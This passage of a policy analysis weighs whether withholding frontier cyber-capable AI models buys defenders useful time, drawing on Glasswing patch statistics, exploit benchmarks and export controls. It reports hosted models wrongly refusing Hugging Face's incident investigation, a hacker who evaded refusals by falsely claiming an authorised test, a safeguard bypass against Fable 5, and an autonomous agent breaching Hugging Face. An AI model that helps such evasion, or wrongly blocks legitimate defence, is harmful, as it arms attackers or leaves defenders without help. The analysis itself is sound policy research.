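Forecasts about the lag can now be tested against Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026 instead of releasing it generally. SC Media reports that the company expected many others to develop models of the same class within six to 12 months, which is between October 2026 and April 2027 if counted from April.

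Whether anyone has matched Mythos Preview depends on which of its abilities is tested. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say Anthropic was most concerned that the model could turn a flaw into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete attack, rather than that it could find flaws.

Some open-weight models already find security flaws as well as closed ones. In Semgrep's test for a common fault, in which a website fails to check whether a user may see a record, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best Claude model 37%. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that in Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on one benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes that benchmark as a test of finding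 known vulnerabilities. In November the Israeli company A Security built new websites with hidden flaws, which no model could have seen in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, while none of the five closed models did better than 86% per run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The five closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test did not directly compare open-weight models with Mythos Preview.

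Open-weight models found it harder to write exploits. Dennison said in the summer that none was close to Mythos Preview at this. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% and GLM-5.2 at 21%. A model earns partial credit for each stage of an attack, up to full control of the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% in July but did not gain full control with any of the 41 flaws.

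GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in August. Anthropic ran it and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench 410 times each. GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits (12%) and Mythos Preview 56 (14%), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference that small could be chance. Z.AI's own average score of 54% for GLM-5.3 is also close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the two may not have run the benchmark in the same way.

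Memory alone cannot explain GLM-5.3's results, because the model also worked on unpublished flaws. In a session with Anthropic's researchers, it found several unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working exploits for six releases of Firefox at about $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

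Both companies behind the ExploitBench figures had reasons to welcome a high score. Z.AI was advertising its model, and Anthropic was arguing that open weights had become dangerous. Other testers placed GLM-5.3 lower. Irregular called it the strongest open-weight model it had tested, but the model completed only three of 13 simulated attacks. Irregular compared the model's results to a progression that began with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Barry put the lag at six to seven months. If he counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

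Open-weight models are still furthest behind at attacking a whole network. The table compares Mythos Preview's scores with the best open-weight results that AISI, CAISI and Anthropic appear to have published.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 56 of 410 | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 |
| CAISI's set of hacking puzzles | 66% | GLM-5.2: 39% |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | 22 of 32 steps | Kimi K3: 17 of 32 steps |
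| Full takeovers in The Last Ones | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 |

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported the first network results for Mythos Preview. Its *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version carried out the six takeovers and also broke into a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about level with Opus 4.6's 16, which would put K3 between five and six months behind.

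K3's single takeover can support either side of the argument. The first closed model to complete the attack did so in April and the first open-weight model in July, so the lag was about three months by the simplest definition. But one success in ten is much less useful than six in ten. With a 10% chance of success per run, an attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Ten tries are easy to make in a simulation, but on a real network someone might notice the failed attacks.

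On this evidence, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits for one browser engine about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sooner than Anthropic had forecast for the field as a whole. No open-weight model appears to have matched Mythos Preview at taking over networks, and the forecast period for that runs until April 2027. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI had improved their models. By July, the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps of the network attack and gained full control on 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws.

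## What a delay of months is worth

The futility argument's third premise is that a delay of a few months is too short to matter. Whether that is true depends on how long defenders need to do their work. A software company can find a flaw, write a patch and send it to users within weeks, while a new vaccine usually takes years.

### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", the limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but the necessary models are not yet widely available. She accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack power grids or release new diseases, that some people will try, and that society is not ready to stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep dangerous models from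 spreading.

She bases this on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. One is the frontier, where models always need enormous computing clusters, so a government can keep track of the few organisations that build them. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The first model with that capability may be extremely expensive, but matching that model costs less every year. Preventing terrorist misuse means restricting a fixed capability, so it keeps getting harder.

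Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that actual nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a real physical bottleneck.

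Toner agrees with many supporters of open weights up to this point, but she thinks they stop too early, because showing that permanent control would fail does not address the attacks. She proposes using the buffer to make society harder to hurt. For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery from major attacks. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many diseases. She offers these as sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

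Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models private for a while, which she supports as a limited form of nonproliferation. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities sooner, so that defenders can start preparing earlier. If evaluators forecast a capability a year before the first closed model has it, and an open-weight model follows six months after that, defenders have 18 months to prepare instead of six.

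*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. It recommends adaptation alongside controls on which systems developers build and how those systems spread, because such controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows and also block beneficial uses. On this definition, a restriction can aid adaptation by limiting diffusion for a few months while people work to reduce the harm that will follow.

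Toner acknowledges that this may not be enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, or infrastructure operators are very slow to change, she expects that AI-aided attacks could still do huge damage. New techniques might also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. She limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

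### Faster progress and the value of a month

The same lag keeps more ability from attackers when AI is improving quickly. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, then an open-weight model *L* months behind is behind by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every four months, then the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for cyber skills means the best closed models can do tasks 2 to 3.4 times as long as open-weight models can. When the closed models can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, open-weight models can do tasks of about five to eight hours. If the doubling took a year, the same lag would be a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5.

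Faster AI progress does not give defenders more working time in a month. A hospital that can restart its systems only on certain nights has the same number of those nights however fast AI improves. Rapid progress therefore makes each month of delay more valuable and also gives defenders more to do in it.

A constant lag between closed and open-weight models protects people each time a new generation is released. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the most capable closed systems. But defenders have to use that time. Suppose a new generation arrives every six months and open-weight models always trail by six. If defenders need four months to prepare for each generation, they are ready before every open-weight release. If they need nine months and can handle only one generation at a time, they finish three months after the first open-weight release and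 a year after the fourth.

### The chance that defenders finish first

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a formula for a "defender-first window", in which a developer gives selected defenders a model before releasing it publicly. The window works only if the defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find an adequate substitute and before the public release.

Let *m* be the rate at which defenders finish deploying their protection, *s* the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and *t* the length of the window in years. The average waits are 1/*m* and 1/*s* years. Commey assumes that the two waits are independent and that each event, if it has not happened yet, is as likely in one week as in any other. The chance that defenders finish in a short interval d*u* around time *u* is then *m*e^(−*mu*) d*u*, and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute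 at that time is e^(−*su*). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

∫₀^*t* *m*e^(−*mu*) e^(−*su*) d*u* = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second lowers that chance when the window is short.

| Average time to deploy | Average time to a substitute | Chance of success in a one-year window |
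|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (*m* = 2.5) | 5.5 months (*s* = 2.18) | 53% |
| 4.8 months (*m* = 2.5) | 9 months (*s* = 1.33) | 64% |
| 2.4 months (*m* = 5) | 5.5 months (*s* = 2.18) | 70% |
| 24 months (*m* = 0.5) | 3 months (*s* = 4) | 11% |

The value of 2.5 for *m* is Commey's illustrative assumption. The substitution time of 5.5 months is the midpoint of AISI's range for cyber capabilities, and nine months is the midpoint of the range for the lag on private benchmarks. Doubling the speed of deployment raises the chance from 53% to 70%, slightly more than it would rise if adversaries took twice as long to find a substitute. The last row is Commey's example of a nearly empty window. Even if that window never closed, the chance could not exceed one in nine, so a developer cannot make up for defenders' slowness by promising them more time.

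The 53% and 64% figures are not forecasts, because they are based on the lag between release dates and not on a measured substitution time, which Commey treats as a separate quantity. A state that steals the weights has a substitute at once, while a small group may need extra weeks to get a published model running. Moonshot, for instance, recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, though 18 could just hold its weights. A substitute also has to be good enough for the particular job. GLM-5.3 may be good enough for attacking browsers but not whole networks.

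The formula also treats substitutes as more unpredictable than they may be. If one always arrived after exactly 5.5 months, defenders with *m* = 2.5 would finish first 68% of the time, rising to 85% if it always arrived after exactly nine months. However, the formula could overstate defenders' success because it covers one representative deployment and assumes that the protection works. An organisation can finish most of its deployments in time and still lose its data through the one it missed.

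### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is the main real-world test so far of giving defenders a head start. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others. These partners would use the unreleased model to secure important software before attackers had anything comparable (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Opus 4.6. These companies employ engineers to repair their own code, so they can act on a finding immediately. The update gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws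 the partners had fixed.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes the results on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the numbers of reports and patches in May. Anthropic (2026) last updated the dashboard on 2 November.

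| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patches that users had installed | No figure | No figure |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic reported no more.

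The same numbers give a rough value for *m*. If the pile of unpatched reports grew steadily, it averaged about 3,000 flaws, and maintainers patched 532 in 0.45 years. That makes *m* about 0.4 a year, less than a sixth of Commey's illustrative value. At that rate, the chance of finishing within a one-year window falls from 53% to 14% if a substitute takes 5.5 months on average, and from 64% to 19% if it takes nine. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some reports are mistaken or trivial. But it also leaves out the time before a maintainer receives a report and before users install the patch.

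The model found flaws much faster than people could check and repair them. By November, six outside security firms and Anthropic staff had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. They confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers by that route. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly, without the same independent check. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, according to the May update, but some maintainers had so many reports waiting that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, is to try to agree on a pace that maintainers can sustain before sending a project many findings.

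Companies working on their own code were far quicker. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for its business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Patching can be much faster when the people who receive a report also control the software and have staff to repair it. Opus 4.7 was already on general sale, so much of the useful defensive work did not require the model that Anthropic was holding back, which complicates the case for selective access.

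Critics have questioned the figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but he drew these numbers from Anthropic's publications. If Claude exaggerates severity, the backlog is less alarming than it looks, and the project has achieved less than it seems.

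Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The number is small, but it shows that other people find the same flaws while a report waits in the queue, and attackers could too.

### From patches to protection

A patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic warns that its count of patches doesn't show how widely users have installed them, and it publishes no count of installations. The US government lists more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. Even so, a critic quoted by CPO Magazine says audits keep finding some of these flaws unfixed after the deadline.

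Publishing a patch can also help attackers for a time, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Once an open-weight model can do this cheaply, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's fixes, every patch starts a race between users installing it and attackers studying it. Withholding Mythos Preview gave maintainers time to write patches, but it does not slow an attacker who uses GLM-5.3 to study them.

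The US government has tried to speed up the repairs with a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) announced in July. It collects reports of flaws from government and industry, checks and ranks them, and passes them to the organisations that need to act. This could spare maintainers duplicate reports. The announcement said that Gold Eagle had begun collecting and ranking flaws, but not how many had been fixed or how long the fixes took.

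Gold Eagle has little power to make anyone use the time. Participation is voluntary (Inside Privacy), and the programme coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Companies also have to trust it with information about their own weaknesses (GovCIO Media, *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The critic quoted by CPO Magazine wanted money for repairs and for open-source maintainers, because coordination does not provide more engineers. Glasswing's backlog supports that criticism, since too few people are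 available there to check reports and write patches.

Other developers have staged access to dangerous cyber skills. The CNN reporter Hadas Gold wrote that some companies had delayed wide release of their most advanced models so that key partners could patch first. In September 2026, OpenAI instead sold GPT-6 Astra to the public in a form that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This lets ordinary customers use the rest of the model, so they lose less than they would if the whole release were delayed. But it produces a head start only if the testers' work leads to patches that other people install.

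### Organisations outside the programme

Selected defenders can protect only part of what attackers might target. Glasswing later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Others benefit too, because a fix in Firefox or Linux helps everyone who updates. Glasswing does much less for a company whose weak point is an old website that only its suppliers use.

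Attackers have been looking for such systems with a free tool called ARTEX, which directs a language model through the stages of a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI, in a notice of 13 November, dated this misuse to at least August. In one campaign, against South Korean financial institutions, attackers took personal data on about 67,000 people. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI said ARTEX was particularly effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals and legacy services.

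The attack tool ARTEX can work with Claude and GPT models as well as Chinese ones. But on the attackers' installations that investigators examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. These models were weaker than Mythos Preview but good enough for the attackers' purposes, so withholding the strongest model gave their victims little protection. Like published weights, the tool is hard to withdraw. Its creator removed the original in October, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that copies and modified versions continue to spread. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) adds that no evidence connects the tool to the outages that hit American banks and other services that month.

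These attacks are evidence that many organisations had not prepared, but they do not show that preparation was impossible. ARTEX produces noisy traffic that can set off alarms, and basic measures such as multifactor authentication and properly maintained logs do not require access to a frontier model. According to AISI, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already urged organisations to invest in such basics.

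Delay might discourage preparation. A manager who hears that a dangerous model is being withheld may postpone an expensive upgrade and be no better prepared when a substitute appears. Toner anticipated this reaction and wrote that anyone who took her argument as a reason to relax had misunderstood it.

Security researchers face a similar problem when they report a software flaw privately. By convention, they publish it after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first, so the software's maker has a limited time to act. A defender-first window could also have a published end date, although this would force a release even if defenders weren't ready. Commey would instead tie the release to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. Waiting for milestones prevents a premature release but weakens the pressure on defenders to hurry, and adversaries looking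 for a substitute will not wait. The date when open-weight models are forecast to catch up may therefore be the more useful deadline, because defenders can't postpone it.

### Postponed and prevented harm

A delay prevents a harm altogether if the defence against it is ready before attackers get the capability. Otherwise some of the harm still happens, but later. Suppose work on a defence starts today and takes *D* months, and attackers get the capability after *L* months. People are then exposed for *D* − *L* months, or not at all if *D* is smaller than *L*.

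| Time needed for the defence | Exposure if the developer publishes today | Exposure after a six-month delay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | None | 100% |
| 9 months | 9 months | 3 months | 67% |
| 5 years | 60 months | 54 months | 10% |

Software flaws can belong to any of the three rows. A browser that updates itself fits the first, and a large company that has to test each patch before installing it fits the second. Medical devices and industrial machines that are hard to update may fit the third. Glasswing's figures suggest that *D* is currently longer than the lag for much open-source software, although maintainers could shorten *D* with more money and staff.

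Some harms have no fix. For example, nothing can make people immune to having their photographs turned into sexual images. Withholding a better image model for six months would spare the people whose photographs would have been abused in that time, which is a real benefit. But after that, the abuse would begin at the same rate as it would have without the delay.

The figures in the table hold only if defenders work equally fast whether or not the developer publishes. For software, publication might speed them up, because thousands of engineers outside the selected group would get the model and everyone else might be frightened into acting. If defenders then needed four and a half months instead of nine, a six-month delay would reduce exposure by only one and a half months, from four and a half to three. If they needed less than three months, withholding would leave people exposed for longer.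 A speedup that large is doubtful for volunteer projects, which already receive more reports than they can handle. It is more plausible for companies that own their code and lack only a good model.

Publication would do much less to speed up biological defences. Vaccines need trials and factories, and more copies of a language model would not remove those bottlenecks. Biology is therefore mostly in the third row, which is why a delay of a few months helped so little in Amodei's example of a weaponised virus. Some measures on Toner's list are faster. A government could buy masks or require DNA suppliers to screen orders well before a new vaccine was ready.

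Even a slightly shorter period of exposure can be worth a great deal when the harm is large enough. If an attack could kill millions of people, cutting that period by 10% might be worth more than eliminating the risk from any single software flaw. But starting early matters more when defences take longer to build. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens, because developers' own tests showed that models were approaching this capability. A government that waits for the first open-weight model with this capability before it starts building defences loses far more time than a developer can gain by withholding its weights.

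## Who obeys a restriction and who gets around it

The months gained by withholding a model are worth little if attackers already have a substitute and only defenders have to wait. Many opponents of restriction think this is what happens. They argue that universities, hospitals and companies respect licences, terms of service and export rules, while criminals and hostile governments ignore them. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, summarised this argument in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*: "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not."

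The claim confuses willingness to break rules with the ability to get the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes adversaries by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long they can work towards a goal. An intelligence agency has plenty of all six, and a lone amateur with a grudge may have almost none. Both would ignore a licence, but only the agency could steal the weights or pay for a substitute. The amateur is an opportunistic actor, who misuses a model only if it is easy to get.

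### The comparison with encryption

People who make this claim often cite the American dispute over encryption in the 1990s. US law then classed strong encryption software as a munition, so browser makers offered a 128-bit version at home and a 40-bit version abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit message in eight days using computers at French research institutions. PGP, a free strong-encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, was circulating worldwide by then. A foreign criminal could therefore use PGP while ordinary foreign customers of American companies had weak protection. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

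The comparison with encryption works well where a strong open-weight substitute already exists, but otherwise it fails for two reasons. First, a competent programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics and anyone with a personal computer could run it, whereas very few organisations can build a frontier model. Second, encryption mainly protects the people who use it, although criminals can also use it to hide. A model that finds software flaws is as useful for breaking into a system as for repairing it, so wider use does not make people safer by default.

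### Licences and terms of service

Meta's licence for its Llama models barred military uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to gather and process military intelligence. Meta said that the use was unauthorised, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was spending so heavily on its own AI. It had no way to take the weights back. A few days later, Meta said it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. Until then, the licence had restricted American contractors who obeyed it more than it restricted the Chinese army researchers.

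This is the clearest example of asymmetric compliance, but it concerns a licence condition on weights that anyone could download, so the army's researchers did not have to steal or rebuild anything. A developer that wants to stop a foreign army from using its model could conclude that a licence will not work and that it should keep the weights private.

Anthropic has had a similar problem with access to a closed model. It already refused to serve companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, but some reached Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. CNA reported that in September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies there. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who specialises in AI, expected the commercial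 effect to be modest because many of the affected groups had already chosen Chinese models.

If Anthropic's 2026 reports of distillation through fraudulent accounts are accurate, the new rule did not stop determined developers. A subsidiary that obeyed the terms lost access to Claude, while laboratories willing to use resellers and false identities kept getting in, though they had to keep paying for new accounts as Anthropic closed old ones. The Chinese army's researchers had no such continuing cost once they had downloaded Llama.

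Much less capable people have also got round the safeguards on closed models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He was careless enough to edit his CV on a server he was launching attacks from. He told the models he was running an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on.

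The hacker got past the model's refusals by lying about his purpose, which suggests that refusals won't reliably stop opportunistic actors. But this was a very small obstacle. A service that checked customers' identities and employers before allowing security work would have required a more difficult lie. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with a model such as Qwen 3.6 on his own computer, where no service would check anything.

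### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Its staff had to work out what the agent did from more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey recounts that they first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the software used to control the compromised machines. Hugging Face, which did not name the providers, attributed the refusals to safeguards that misclassified the investigation as an attack.

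The staff then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis. They also avoided sending sensitive records, including details of compromised credentials, to another company. OpenAI later said the main cause of the break-in was an internal research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The attacking model therefore worked under fewer restrictions than the models the defenders tried first.

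This is strong evidence that safeguards can obstruct legitimate work at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence about wrongdoers who evade rules, because the attacking model belonged to a developer that could set its own safeguards. It is also only one case, and Commey notes that nobody has estimated how often providers refuse such work, how long an exemption would have taken, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed to the result.

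GLM-5.2 was good enough for the defenders, although it was about four months behind the best closed models on short cyber tasks. The case therefore supports having a capable open-weight model available more than it supports publishing every frontier model. Hugging Face also has unusual expertise in running large models. A small hospital in the same position might not have been able to use GLM-5.2, even though the weights were free.

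Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders prepare a vetted model on their own machines for work that hosted models refuse. Commey points out that this model doesn't have to be public. He also suggests an emergency mode in which a provider relaxes its refusals for identified responders, records what they do and reviews it afterwards. This mode would help organisations that cannot run a large model, but they would have to arrange it before an attack and trust the provider with the evidence.

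### The June 2026 directive

A month before the Hugging Face break-in, a government order had cut defenders off from two of the most capable closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strict safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing.

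On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the controls the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

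Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's letter relied on a 2018 law allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The letter also cited a regulation that lets the department tell a company that particular exports need a licence. Harvard Law Review called it unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreign user.

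The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the weaker models Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it had shared the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

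Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a congressional committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

Within days, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, asked the government to reverse the order. Their letter, *On transparent AI cyber protections*, mocked Fable 5's strict safeguards but mainly objected that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports their argument that attackers could get the disputed capability from other models, including Kimi 2.7. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether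 open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted and whether it had tested every model against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

The signatories' list of alternatives weakens their own argument as well as the government's. Defenders could use GPT-5.5 and Kimi 2.7 just as attackers could, so losing the disputed capability in Fable 5 cannot have hurt them much. The better complaint is that Fable 5 was more useful than its substitutes for other work, and that defenders were in a hurry to fix flaws. Mythos 5 is a stronger example of harm to defenders, because only vetted organisations had it and, according to Stamos, only it and Mythos Preview could turn demonstrations of flaws into fully autonomous attacks. Switching off Mythos 5 therefore deprived defenders of a tool that attackers were not supposed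 to have.

Only Anthropic chose whether to comply with the directive. Criminals and hospitals with Fable 5 accounts lost access at the same moment. The government wanted to exclude foreigners and ended up excluding everyone, but the order was hard to evade. If Anthropic had published the weights three days earlier, people with copies could have kept using them.

On 26 June the department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at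 the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The episode continued to inconvenience ordinary users after Fable 5 came back. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. A malicious user could avoid the filter by switching to one of the weaker models that had found the same flaws.

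### Rules for suppliers and small obstacles

Laws often work by binding a few suppliers instead of every user. American chip rules, for example, require the supplier to get a licence. A smuggler will not apply for one, but a large manufacturer or cloud company has too much to lose to ignore the requirement. The users' honesty matters less when they all depend on a supplier that complies.

A company that hosts a closed model controls access to it, so compliance with its restrictions depends more on how well the company enforces them than on users' good faith. A developer that publishes weights gives up control over other people's copies and has to rely on that good faith. The way a model is released therefore partly determines whether some users obey a restriction while others get around it.

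Even weak enforcement might deter people who would not go to much trouble, and research on other kinds of cybercrime gives some idea of how large the effect is. "Booter" services charge customers a few tens of dollars a month to knock websites offline, so the customers need little skill. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) studied five years of attack records and found that recorded attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks after an FBI operation in December 2018 closed several services and led to arrests. Closing a single service had a briefer effect.

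More professional criminals also recover, but recovery takes work. Uren reports that police disrupted the malware service Bumblebee in May 2024 and that it was back by October. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six. After police closed the Rhadamanthys service in November 2025, its customers had to spend time rebuilding their attacks around other tools, according to the security company Proofpoint. Some malware sellers also became more careful about whom they sold to.

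Uren compares these operations to mowing a lawn, which is worth doing even though the grass grows back. But he calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The two views are compatible, because police can repeatedly seize a criminal's servers but cannot seize every copy of a published model. This reasoning applies much less to a model that its developer has kept private, since an interruption of three to six months would last about as long as the lag between closed and open-weight models, by many estimates.

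The booter study measured attacks that depend on a paid service, so its one-third reduction cannot be applied directly to AI. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has yet measured, including the harm done by attackers who can attack only because public access is easy. The spread of the free attack tool ARTEX suggests that convenience attracts attackers, but it does not show how many would otherwise have found another method.

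### Three groups and their substitutes

Commey models the dispute by asking how much a release adds for each group of users. If the developer withholds the AI model, sophisticated adversaries can look for a substitute. Defenders, who include many small organisations and software maintainers, can also look for one but may be slower. Opportunistic adversaries may have no substitute.

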